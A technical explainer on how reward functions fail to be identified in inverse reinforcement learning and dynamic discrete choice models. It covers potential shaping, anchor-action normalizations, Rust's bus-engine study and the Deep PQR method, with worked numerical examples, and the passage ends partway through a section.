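# Econometric normalizations and anchor actions in deep inverse reinforcement learning

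## Why observed choices do not determine a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that starts from a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. A reward function is a rule that scores every action in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Economists have worked on much the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They estimate the preferences of people who repeatedly choose from a short list of actions, where each choice changes what they face next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers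 fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other.

In both econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions explain the same choices equally well, and observing more choices of the same kind does not narrow them down. Neural networks do not solve this problem and may make it more visible, because a flexible network can represent rival rewards that a simple formula would have excluded by accident. Econometricians usually pick one of these reward functions by imposing a condition called a normalization. They assume that the payoff of one action, the anchor action, is known in advance.

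### A coffee card

Suppose a customer with a loyalty card passes a café every morning. One paid coffee fills the card, and a full card earns a free cup, which empties the card again.

The *state* s is the relevant part of the situation, here whether the card is empty or full. The *action* a is to take a coffee or to walk past. The *transition law* P gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. Nothing is random here, because taking a coffee always switches the card between empty and full, and walking past leaves it unchanged. The *reward* r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, is the immediate payoff, roughly the pleasure of the cup minus its price. The *discount factor* β, a number below one, is the weight the customer puts on tomorrow's prospects. The *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that the customer takes action a in state s.

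Suppose a very long record shows that the customer takes a coffee on half of the mornings when the card is empty and on 80% of the mornings when it is full. This record does not determine how much the customer likes coffee, because buying a coffee on an empty card also earns a free cup for the next day. We cannot tell how much of the purchase is for the drink and how much is for the free cup.

### The model that both fields use

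Two more quantities connect the reward to the policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows. The soft value V(s) is the value of being in a state at all. With s′ for the next state and E for the average over the transition law, they satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equation*. The log of the sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of the maximum of Q over actions, which an ordinary Bellman equation would use, and exceeds that maximum by at most the log of the number of actions. The third line is the logit, or softmax, rule, under which actions with higher Q are more likely and no action has probability zero. For a given reward, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, because substituting a guess for Q into the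 right-hand side multiplies the error by at most β each time. The proof below uses this fact.

Economists reach these equations by adding a taste shock to the reward of each action every period. The customer sees the shock (a bad night's sleep, a long queue) and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model maxima, then a customer who always picks the best action looks to the analyst like someone who picks at random with logit probabilities. Machine learning researchers leave out the shocks and give the agent a reason to randomize. They add a bonus to each period's reward equal to the entropy of the policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models share one Q-function and one policy when the shocks have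 mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has weight one. An analyst with only a log of states and actions could not then tell which model produced it. Rawat and Rust find it hard to see why a person would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. The economists' model does not assume that anyone does, because in it the same term is the average shock that comes with the chosen action.

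The noise in this model helps the analyst. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy without randomness reveals only which action has the highest value, not how much higher that value is. A constant reward would then be consistent with any behaviour, since every action would be optimal. Logit probabilities also reveal the differences in value between actions, but these still do not determine the reward function.

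### The ambiguity, and a proof

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the analyst knows the policy and the transition law exactly, so that sampling error plays no role. With a long enough record, the analyst could estimate both by counting, provided every state and action keeps recurring. The remaining question is *identification*, or whether unlimited data of this kind would determine a single reward function.

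Taking logs of the logit rule for two actions in the same state and subtracting, the soft value drops out:

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The observed choices determine differences in Q. With a full card, Q for buying the coffee exceeds Q for walking past by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and with an empty card the two are equal. If the customer ignored the future, β would be zero and Q would equal r, so these would also be differences in reward. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) stress in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that when β is positive, the choices do not determine even the difference in reward between two actions.

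Here is why. Take any function Φ(s) of the state, and build a second reward from the first:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s,a].

Machine learners call this *potential shaping*, and Φ the potential. Now try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as the Q-function for the new reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, it comes straight out of the log of the sum, and the new soft value is Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Putting this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives

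r̃(s,a) + β E[Ṽ(s′) | s,a]
= r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s,a] + β E[V(s′) | s,a] + β E[Φ(s′) | s,a]
= Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The two expected potentials cancel, so the guess Q̃ solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so Q̃ is the Q-function of the new reward. The new policy is exp(Q + Φ − V − Φ) = exp(Q − V), which is the old policy.

The new reward adds Φ of today's state and subtracts the discounted Φ of tomorrow's state. In the discounted sum over all future days, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only Φ of the present state, which no choice made now can change. Adding the same constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is constant.

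The term comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy when training an agent. They showed that adding potential terms always preserves it and that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment. Rescaling is not part of the ambiguity in the logit model, because the unit scale of the shocks fixes the units of reward. Doubling every reward would make the customer's choices observably less random.

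The numbers in the coffee card example are small enough to check by hand. With β = 1/2, both reward functions in this table produce exactly the observed probabilities.

| Card | Action | Observed probability | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Take a coffee | 0.5 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| Empty | Walk past | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Full | Take a coffee | 0.8 | 2.30 | −0.22 |
| Full | Walk past | 0.2 | 0 | −1.61 |

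Under reward A, a paid coffee is not worth its price in itself. The customer buys coffee half the time only because a full card is worth 3.22 and an empty one 1.39, and half of that gap, 0.92, exactly offsets the loss. Under reward B, the customer is indifferent between a paid coffee and no coffee, and the card does not affect the choice. The two rewards therefore differ on whether the customer thinks the coffee is worth its price, and observing more choices at this café would not show which is right.

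### Nothing else is ambiguous

It would be worse if potential shaping were only one source of confusion among several. With the transition law and the discount factor fixed, it is the only one. Suppose rewards r₁ and r₂, with soft values V₁ and V₂, lead to the same policy. Substituting the Q-function into the log of the logit rule gives

log π(a|s) = r₁(s,a) + β E[V₁(s′) | s,a] − V₁(s),

and the same line holds with r₂ and V₂. Subtract one from the other and rearrange:

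r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = [V₁(s) − V₂(s)] − β E[V₁(s′) − V₂(s′) | s,a].

That is potential shaping, with Φ equal to V₁ − V₂.

Magnac and Thesmar published the result first, in other vocabulary. They worked with two periods and allowed any known distribution of taste shocks, Gumbel or not. Fix the discount factor, that distribution, and the present and future preferences for one reference action, their Proposition 2 runs, and exactly one set of utilities for the remaining actions fits the data. Fix them differently and another set fits just as well. Cao and colleagues proved the version for an endless horizon and an entropy bonus, apparently without knowing of the earlier one; Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call it a rediscovery. Cao and colleagues put it in the form that is easiest to use. Choose any function v of the state,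 and

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′) | s,a]

is the one and only reward that produces the policy π and has v as its soft value. Every choice of v is allowed. The policy by itself carries no information about the value function.

This does not depend on the logit form. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its analysis to agents who maximize reward with a smooth, strongly convex penalty on the policy in place of entropy. The recovered reward changes with the penalty, but the condition for identifying it stays the same.

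The condition that β is fixed does matter. Magnac and Thesmar cite an observation by the economist Charles Manski that any forward-looking model of this kind fits the data exactly as well as some model in which the agent ignores the future. The simplest choice of v shows how that can be. Put v = 0 in every state, and the formula collapses to

r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

The log of the observed choice probability (reward B in the table) is a valid reward. An agent with this reward chooses actions with exactly the observed probabilities. The soft value is zero everywhere, because the exponentials of the log probabilities sum to one and the log of one is zero, and the soft Bellman equation holds. Rawat and Rust call this reward the "trivial estimator". It involves neither β nor P, so it fits perfectly for any discount factor and any transition law. A good fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence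 that a method has found the true reward. Cao and colleagues add that many maximum-entropy methods start from a formula for trajectory probabilities that amounts to treating the value function as constant, so these methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

### One number per state

A reward function over n states and k actions consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Observed choices therefore leave n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The coffee card has four rewards and two observed frequencies, which leaves two missing numbers, the values of an empty card and a full card. In problems that call for deep learning, where a state may be an image or a page of text, the missing numbers form a whole function of the state.

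Something other than the observed choices has to determine the reward. One option is a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transition laws, determines the reward up to a constant. In the coffee example, the second agent could be a customer at a café with a different card scheme, if the analyst can find one and is willing to assume that both customers have the same tastes. A known deadline can also help. If the reward stays the same from day to day and the available actions lead to varied enough futures, the way choices shift as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. Magnac and Thesmar found that a terminal date falls far short of solving the problem, but they treat the date as part of the state and let preferences change with it, while the deadline result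 assumes that preferences stay fixed.

Many datasets include neither a second environment nor a useful deadline. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues reach the usual conclusion that researchers must impose further restrictions. One such restriction is a formula for the reward with few enough parameters. Another is a known reward for one action in every state, which supplies exactly n numbers. Reward A came from this second restriction, with the reward for walking past fixed at zero.

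### Who can ignore the gap

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) develops this point into a general method for comparing sources of data with uses of the learned reward. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate the expert in the same environment needs only π. Every reward in the shaped family leads to the same π, so it does not matter which one the algorithm finds, and the engineer can skip the reward and fit the choice probabilities directly. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward.

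Economists mostly want a reward function so that they can compute counterfactuals, which are predictions of behaviour after the rewards, the available actions or the transition law have changed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly ever varied it, so past Danish choices don't show what people would do under a low tax. A team of economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute outcomes under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

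A reward that only reproduces the old behaviour is not enough for that purpose, because two rewards can imply the same behaviour in the old environment and different behaviour in the new one. If the café withdrew its card, the customer with reward A would buy a coffee on 29% of mornings, and the customer with reward B would still buy one on half of them.

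## The econometric source: bus engines and the zero-payoff outside option

The practice of fixing one action's payoff comes from models of a single choice, where it doesn't change the predicted choices. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings and drives on the others, and today's trip has no effect on tomorrow's. Under the logit rule, the log of the odds, log(0.8/0.2) or 1.39, is the utility of the bus minus the utility of the car. Utilities of 1.39 and 0 produce these choices, and so do 101.39 and 100. Since only the difference matters, the analyst sets the utility of one option to zero and measures the other against it. In studies of shopping, the option set to zero is usually to buy nothing, hence the name "outside option".

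The analyst can even set the zero point for payoffs separately in each state. The commuter may dislike all travel more in the rain, but subtracting the same amount from both options' payoffs on wet days doesn't change the choice between them.

That freedom disappears when actions change the state. Adding 100 to the payoff of every action a firm can take once it owns a second factory makes building that factory much more attractive. In a dynamic model, setting the anchor action's payoff to zero in every state is therefore a substantive assumption that the state doesn't affect that payoff. Economists look for an action for which this is believable. A firm that never enters a market earns nothing there, and neither does a firm that has left, whatever its former size. The assumption is still open to doubt for exit, because a large firm may have a plant to sell or workers to compensate when it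 leaves.

The normalization is harmless for state variables that the choice does not affect. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, studied how American married couples chose between no contraception, temporary methods such as the pill, and sterilization. The cost or inconvenience of each method could vary with the woman's age and education, and Hotz and Miller set this part of the payoff to zero for sterilization at every age, "without loss of generality". The choice of method does not affect the woman's future age or education, so subtracting the same function of the two from all three payoffs does not change which option the couple prefers. Hotz and Miller could not have done the same with the number of children, which does depend on the choice.

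### Harold Zurcher's engines

The standard example of a dynamic choice model comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he could keep each bus's engine or replace it with one rebuilt in the company's own shop. Zurcher gave Rust his records from December 1974 to May 1985, and Rust fitted the model to 104 of the newer buses. Across the fleet, the engines Zurcher replaced had lasted more than five years and 200,000 miles on average.

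The state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Apart from the shocks, the two actions pay

r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0).

Here c(x) is the expected monthly cost of running a bus with mileage x. It includes maintenance, fuel, insurance, and Zurcher's unrecorded estimate of what breakdowns cost in lost passengers and goodwill. RC is the cost of a replacement engine, less the scrap value of the old one. The term c(0) appears in the second line because a bus with a new engine still has running costs that month. The shocks represent information Zurcher had that Rust didn't observe, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, or that every service bay in the shop was full.

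Since adding a constant to every reward does not change any choice, Rust sets c(0) = 0 and interprets c(x) as the extra cost of a worn engine. The payoff of replacement is then −RC at every mileage, and only the payoff of keeping the engine depends on the state.

### Is the replacement payoff known?

Kang presents replacement as the anchor action in this model and describes its payoff as "not something to be estimated from data". This contradicts Rust's paper, in which Rust estimates RC by maximum likelihood. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and a running cost that rises linearly with mileage, the estimate is 11.73 for the newest buses, 10.08 for the 1975 buses and 9.76 for all of them together. These estimates are not especially precise, with standard errors of 2.60, 1.58 and 1.23.

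Rust had Zurcher's figures for replacement costs, which averaged $9,499 for the newest buses, but used them only after estimating the model, to convert its units into dollars. On that conversion, Zurcher acted as if monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newest buses and by $1.70 on the 1975 ones. This difference explains why he replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) recomputed all twelve of Rust's sets of estimates after resolving discrepancies in how the archives had processed the data, and found only modest differences.

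Rust's scheme does fit the anchor-action pattern, though in a less direct way than Kang suggests. Rust divides mileage into 90 intervals, which makes 180 rewards and 90 observed choice probabilities and leaves 90 numbers missing. The assumption that replacement pays the same at every mileage supplies 89 of them, and c(0) = 0 supplies the last. In the terms of anchor actions, g(x) = −RC in every state, with one unknown constant that the condition at zero mileage settles. To see how, note that a bus at zero mileage faces the same future whether Zurcher keeps its engine or replaces it. The continuation values cancel, and the log-odds there are a plain difference in reward:

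log π(keep|0) − log π(replace|0) = r(0, keep) − r(0, replace) = RC.

Unlimited data would therefore reveal RC, but real data fall far short because nobody replaces a new engine. An RC of 11.73 implies odds of about 124,000 to one against doing so, and among the buses Rust used, the earliest replacement came at 121,300 miles. The estimate therefore relies on the formula for c(x) to extrapolate from the mileages where replacements happened down to zero. Rust tried several formulas, and a statistical test could not reject any of those that could be fitted. To help choose among them, Rust asked Zurcher which curve of replacement probability against mileage looked most like his own behaviour, and Zurcher picked the ones produced by the straight-line and square-root formulas.

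If Rust had set the payoff of replacement to zero, every reward would be higher by RC, and Zurcher would collect that extra amount each month whatever he did. His choices would be the same, and so would any prediction about how he would respond if buses began to cover more miles a month. The assumption that RC is constant, however, could be wrong. It implies that a replacement costs the same after 120,000 miles as after 380,000, but the shop was overhauling used engines, and a badly worn one may well have needed more parts. Zurcher's cost figures are averages over groups of buses, so they do not show whether it did.

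It also matters which action gets the fixed payoff. The lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach* use Zurcher's buses as their running example and set the payoff of keeping the engine, coded as action 0, to zero. This normalization can fit the choices just as well. Taken literally, however, it unrealistically implies that a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs no more to run than one with none, and the recovered payoff of replacement has to vary with mileage to compensate.

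### From choice probabilities to rewards

Once the analyst has an anchor payoff g(s) for every state, the rewards of all the other actions follow in three steps.

The first step is the log-odds equation from the coffee card example, with the anchor as the comparison action:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,anchor) = log π(a|s) − log π(anchor|s).

This is the logit case of the Hotz-Miller inversion. Hotz and Miller proved that for any known shock distribution with a well-defined density, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences in value between the actions. The formula uses logs when the shocks are Gumbel, and another distribution would give another formula. The analyst then knows every Q in a state up to a constant common to all actions.

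The second step finds that level. The logit rule for the anchor action can be written as Q(s,anchor) = V(s) + log π(anchor|s). The soft Bellman equation for the same action is Q(s,anchor) = g(s) + β E[V(s′) | s,anchor]. Equating the two gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(anchor|s) + β E[V(s′) | s,anchor].

The only unknown is V. Like the soft Bellman equation, this equation defines a contraction, so it has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. With n states, it is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns.

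By the logit rule, the middle term, −log π(anchor|s), equals V(s) − Q(s,anchor). This is how much the agent gains from being free to choose this period instead of having to take the anchor action. The gain is close to zero for an agent that takes the anchor action nearly every time. V(s) is then the discounted sum of anchor payoffs and these gains along the path the agent would follow by taking the anchor action forever.

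The third step rearranges the soft Bellman equation to get the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s′) | s,a].

Authors in both fields usually credit this recovery to Magnac and Thesmar, which is partly fair. Their two-period proof requires the reference action's value in the next period as well as its payoff today. In an infinite-horizon problem with unchanging rewards, today's payoff is enough because the second step above gives the next period's value. *Hotz-Miller approach* attributes its infinite-horizon version of the argument to a 2005 paper by Bajari and Hong. Most presentations set the anchor payoff g(s) to zero, but *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for econirl's collection of reward estimators, states the result for any known anchor payoff. That would cover a firm that could sell its plant, if the analyst knew the sale price.

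The anchor action in these models is often irreversible, as exit and sterilization are. This simplifies the computation, but Magnac and Thesmar show that assuming irreversibility adds no information about utilities, so the analyst still has to assume a payoff for that action to identify the reward.

### Two states worked through

In a simple example, an agent moves between two states, A and B. The action "wait" leaves the agent in the same state and has a payoff of 0, and the action "act" moves the agent to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. In the observed data, the agent waits half the time in A and 80% of the time in B.

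Waiting is the anchor action, and because it never changes the state, the second step gives one short equation for each state:

V(A) = −log 0.5 + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 0.693/0.1 = 6.93

V(B) = −log 0.8 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 0.223/0.1 = 2.23.

The Q-function for waiting is 0.9 times the value of staying put, which is 6.24 in A and 2.01 in B. In A the two actions are equally likely, so Q for acting is also 6.24. In B it is lower than Q for waiting by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which leaves 0.62. The rewards are then

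r(A,act) = 6.24 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 4.23

r(B,act) = 0.62 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −5.62.

The log-odds of acting, 0 in A and −1.39 in B, combine the immediate payoff with the change in discounted future value, so an analyst who took them as the rewards would be wrong in both states. A is worth 4.70 more than B, so leaving A loses 0.9 × 4.70 = 4.23 in discounted future value. Since the agent still leaves half the time, the immediate payoff from acting in A must be 4.23. In B, acting gains the same 4.23 in future value, yet the agent acts only one time in five, so the immediate payoff must be −1.39 − 4.23 = −5.62.

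All this holds if waiting has a payoff of zero in both states. A false anchor payoff would give different rewards that reproduce the same choices, and according to econirl, the choices do not prove that the anchor is correct.

Magnac and Thesmar show that even without an anchor payoff, the data determine the difference in value between two particular plans, provided the discount factor and shock distribution are known. In this example, one plan is to act today, wait tomorrow and choose freely after that; the other is to wait on both days and then choose freely. Starting from A, the first plan is better by 0.42, whatever the payoff of waiting in either state. This difference establishes the agent's preference between sequences of actions, but it does not separate the payoff of acting from the payoff of waiting in another state.

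### What the analyst must already know

Besides the anchor payoff, the recovery takes as given the discount factor β, the transition law P and the distribution of the shocks. In the two-state example, the discount factor has a very large effect on the recovered payoffs. Every row of this table reproduces the observed choices exactly, with the payoff from waiting set to zero.

| Discount factor | r(A,act) | r(B,act) |
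|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −1.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.23 | −5.62 |
| 0.95 | 8.93 | −10.32 |

The bus data show the same thing. Rust fitted the model with β at 0.9999 and again with β at zero, which assumes that Zurcher replaces an engine only when the current month's costs justify it. On the newest buses, the version with β at zero needs a running cost that climbs with mileage almost 23 times as steeply. If the running cost is linear in mileage, the forward-looking version fits those buses significantly better, by 2.4 points of log-likelihood. That advantage shrinks to 0.1 with a cubic cost and vanishes when each mileage interval has its own freely estimated cost, so it depends on the assumption of linearity. Rust acknowledges that the data cannot identify β without prior knowledge of the form of the payoffs, but argues that a β of zero implies implausibly steep costs.

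The choice affects predictions. Rust used both versions to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace if engine parts became cheaper or more expensive, a counterfactual that could not be estimated directly from the records because the price had hardly varied. The two predictions match at the actual price but diverge at higher and lower prices, with the shortsighted Zurcher much more sensitive to price.

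The analyst can estimate the transition law from the same records, but recovering the payoffs requires the law that the agent believed in when choosing. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the two coincide. This is easy to accept for Zurcher, who had more than 20 years' experience in bus maintenance, but it would be harder to accept for a couple deciding about their first child. Analysts usually choose the distribution of the shocks for convenience.

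The second step uses the log of the anchor action's probability, so the agent must also take that action in every state often enough for the analyst to measure its frequency. In the bus engine example, replacement has a believable constant payoff, but Zurcher never chose it at low mileage. Keeping the engine is common at every mileage, but its payoff certainly varies. Measurement errors in one state also affect the rewards recovered in others. If the analyst in the two-state example wrongly measured the frequency of waiting in B as 75%, the recovered reward for acting in A would drop from 4.23 to 3.65, even though the frequencies for A were exactly right.

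### Two ways to estimate the model

The analyst cannot estimate every choice probability well from a short record. The usual remedy is to write the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters, as Rust does with RC and the slope of c(x), and find the parameter values that best explain the choices. Economists have two main ways of doing this, and the deep-learning methods use parts of both.

Rust's estimation method is the *nested fixed-point algorithm*. It first estimates the transition law from the mileage records alone. An outer loop then searches for the reward parameters that maximize the likelihood of Zurcher's observed choices. For each set of parameters it tries, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation to find the choice probabilities they imply. The final likelihood estimates are statistically efficient, meaning they make full use of the data. The fitted model can also predict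 behaviour under a new price or transition law, because the algorithm already includes a Bellman solver.

The drawback is that the computer must solve the whole decision problem for every proposed set of parameter values. On Rust's IBM PC, one solution with 90 mileage intervals took about a minute, and one evaluation of the likelihood on some 16,000 monthly observations took four minutes. Those times were tolerable, but Rust's general-purpose routine solves a system of linear equations, which takes work that grows with roughly the cube of the number of states. Adding a second state variable with 90 levels, such as the bus's age in months, would make 8,100 states, and one solution by the same method on the same machine would take well over a year. Computers are far faster now, but each further variable with 90 levels would still multiply the number of states by 90.

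Hotz and Miller wanted to avoid solving the model repeatedly, because their couples' state included the ages of all their children, which made the nested approach prohibitive. In their *two-step* method, the analyst first estimates the choice probabilities and the transition law directly from the data, by counting or by averaging over similar cases. The inversion turns these probabilities into information about value. For any proposed reward parameters, the analyst can then compute what each action is worth without solving for the optimal behaviour, because the agents have in effect already done so and their choice frequencies reflect the solution. The second step picks the parameters whose predicted choices come closest to the observed ones.

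The value of an action normally depends on choice probabilities in all the later periods it could lead to. *Hotz-Miller approach* describes one way to calculate this value, which is to simulate many possible futures from the estimated choice frequencies and average the discounted payoffs along them. Most of this work is unnecessary if one of the available choices is a final action, such as sterilization. No decisions remain after a final action, so its value follows from a formula, and the analyst needs choice probabilities only one period ahead.

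The method saves computation, but any error in the first step passes into the second, and the first step needs data on every situation the agents might reach. Hotz and Miller point out that a finite sample may contain no observations of some situations, and that with continuous variables no two people share exactly the same history. Averaging over similar cases fills the gaps but introduces a bias, for which they derive a correction. The estimated frequencies also describe behaviour under the old rules, so predicting the response to a rule change generally still requires solving the decision problem, though only once for each new set of rules.

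Both methods work best when there are few enough states to list in a table. When a state is a long purchase history or an image, the table is too large for solving the Bellman equation in the nested method to be practical, and states repeat too rarely for the two-step method to count the choices made in each one. A neural network can replace the table in either method by learning the choice probabilities, the value function or both from similar states.

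## Deep PQR: neural networks with one action's reward fixed

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) replaced the tables of the two-step method with neural networks, bringing the anchor action into deep inverse reinforcement learning. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order. Unlike some earlier deep methods, it lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and it lets the next state be random. But the analyst must supply an anchor action, typically doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Kang and colleagues later took their anchor assumption from this paper.

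### From a log of choices to a reward

The first stage estimates the policy. Geng and colleagues suggest an adversarial imitation method such as AIRL, which trains one network to act and a second to distinguish its actions from the recorded ones. AIRL also produces a reward function, but Deep PQR keeps only the policy, so AIRL's reward doesn't have to be right, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. Any other way of estimating the choice probabilities would also work, including a plain classifier that predicts the action from the state.

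The second stage finds the Q-function of the anchor action, written here as Q_A(s). By the logit rule, V(s) = Q_A(s) − log π(anchor|s), so the soft Bellman equation for the anchor becomes

Q_A(s) = g(s) + β E[Q_A(s′) − log π(anchor|s′) | s, anchor].

Deep PQR solves this equation by *fitted Q-iteration*, which does not need a table of states. It keeps only the records in which the agent took the anchor action and starts from a guess for Q_A, say zero everywhere. It computes the right-hand side for each record from the current guess and the observed next state, then trains a network to predict these values from the present states. The trained network becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. Fitted Q-iteration ordinarily compares all the actions available in the next state, but here it considers only the anchor action.

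In the two-state example with waiting as the anchor, Q_A should be 6.24 in state A and 2.01 in state B. Starting from zero, the estimates reach 0.62 and 0.20 after one round. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so ten rounds close 65% of the original gap and fifty close more than 99%.

The Q-functions of the other actions then need no further training, because each one equals Q_A plus the log-odds of that action against the anchor, as in the Hotz-Miller inversion.

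The last step is to subtract the discounted value of the next state. The analyst does not know the transition law, and each record contains only one draw from it. Deep PQR therefore trains another network, this time on the records for all actions, to predict Q_A(s′) − log π(anchor|s′) from the current state and action. Because training minimizes squared error, the network's output estimates the conditional mean of this target, E[V(s′)|s,a], without a separate model of the transitions. Subtracting β times this output from Q(s,a) gives the reward.

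### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *Deep PQR* shows that the method recovers the true Q-function and the true reward in the ideal case where the analyst knows the transition law and the exact policy. The method is the three-step recovery from the bus-engine literature in new notation, and its accuracy likewise depends on the accuracy of the anchor payoff.

The second theorem bounds the average error when networks have to learn everything from n records. It has three main sources of error.

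| Source of error | Factor in the bound on the reward error | With β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the anchor's Q-function in each round | (1 + β)C/(1 − β) | 19C |
| Fitting the value of the next state | 1 | 1 |
| Largest error in any log probability | 2/(1 − β) | 20 |

The theorem does not specify the constant C, so nobody can use the bound to compute a margin of error. Two smaller terms shrink as the number of rounds and the number of records grow.

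The factor of 20 comes from adding up the errors in the reward formula when the discount factor β is 0.9. If no estimated log probability is off by more than ε, the error in V is at most ε(1 + β + β² + …), or ε/(1 − β), because V adds up −log π(anchor) along the path of repeated anchor actions. The three terms in Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward, log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s,a], can then be off by up to ε, ε/(1 − β) and βε/(1 − β), which add up to 2ε/(1 − β). Geng and colleagues conclude that policy error "does not significantly accumulate or explode". That seems too optimistic, since probabilities that are wrong by about 10% could shift a reward by 2 with a discount factor of 0.9, and by 4 with 0.95.

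The theory shows a benefit from considering only one action. The error from fitting the Q-function grows by a factor of C/(1 − β), compared with the 2βC/(1 − β)² that Geng and colleagues cite for general fitted Q-iteration. At a discount factor of β = 0.9, these factors are 10C and 180C.

The policy-error term in the paper's bound for the Q-function, βε/(1 − β), mistakenly leaves out the error from adding the log-odds. If β were zero, this term would be zero, but the Q-function would still contain policy error because it would consist of the estimated log-odds and the known anchor payoff. A lemma in the supplement includes the missing 2ε, and the mistake does not affect the bound for the reward.

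A more serious weakness is that ε is the largest error over all states and actions. Training a classifier by maximum likelihood keeps its average error small, but the classifier can still be badly wrong about an action the agent almost never takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces this condition with one on the average error, which likelihood training can more plausibly meet, but still assumes a minimum probability for every action.

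### The synthetic test

Geng and colleagues built an artificial environment so that they could compare the recovered reward with the true one. It had five actions, a nonlinear reward and mostly deterministic transitions, and they ran it with 5, 10, 20 and 40 state variables. Action 0 always had a reward of zero and served as the anchor. They trained an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and recorded 50,000 steps of its behaviour.

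The Deep PQR paper compares its method with three others. The version of MaxEnt-IRL it uses estimates a Q-function and treats it as the reward. D-AIRL is a version of AIRL that tries to separate the reward from the effects of the environment, under the assumptions that the reward depends only on the state and that transitions are deterministic. SPL-GD comes from the dynamic discrete choice literature and models the reward as a linear function.

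In the paper's plots, Deep PQR has the smallest reward error at all four sizes, and MaxEnt-IRL has the largest. Errors grow with the number of state variables. The plots cut off squared errors above 9, so they do not show how bad the worst estimates were. In a separate comparison of Q-functions, Deep PQR beats MaxEnt-IRL after enough training but performs poorly early on. Geng and colleagues attribute the poor early results to adding the outputs of three networks, each with its own error.

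The experiment's design favoured the rival methods in some ways. For the Q-function comparison, Geng and colleagues gave MaxEnt-IRL the true Q-value at one reference point. They gave SPL-GD the true Q-function and value function, so its errors probably came mostly from fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear reward. They attribute D-AIRL's errors to both of its assumptions, but most transitions in this environment were deterministic, so the assumption about rewards probably caused most of them. For the same reason, the experiment is a weak test of how well Deep PQR handles random transitions.

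### Why subtracting the anchor's reward is not enough

Only Deep PQR used the fact that action 0 has zero reward. To make the comparison fair, Geng and colleagues "grounded" the other methods' rewards by subtracting the estimated reward of action 0 in each state from the estimated rewards of all five actions. Every method then gave this anchor action its true reward of zero.

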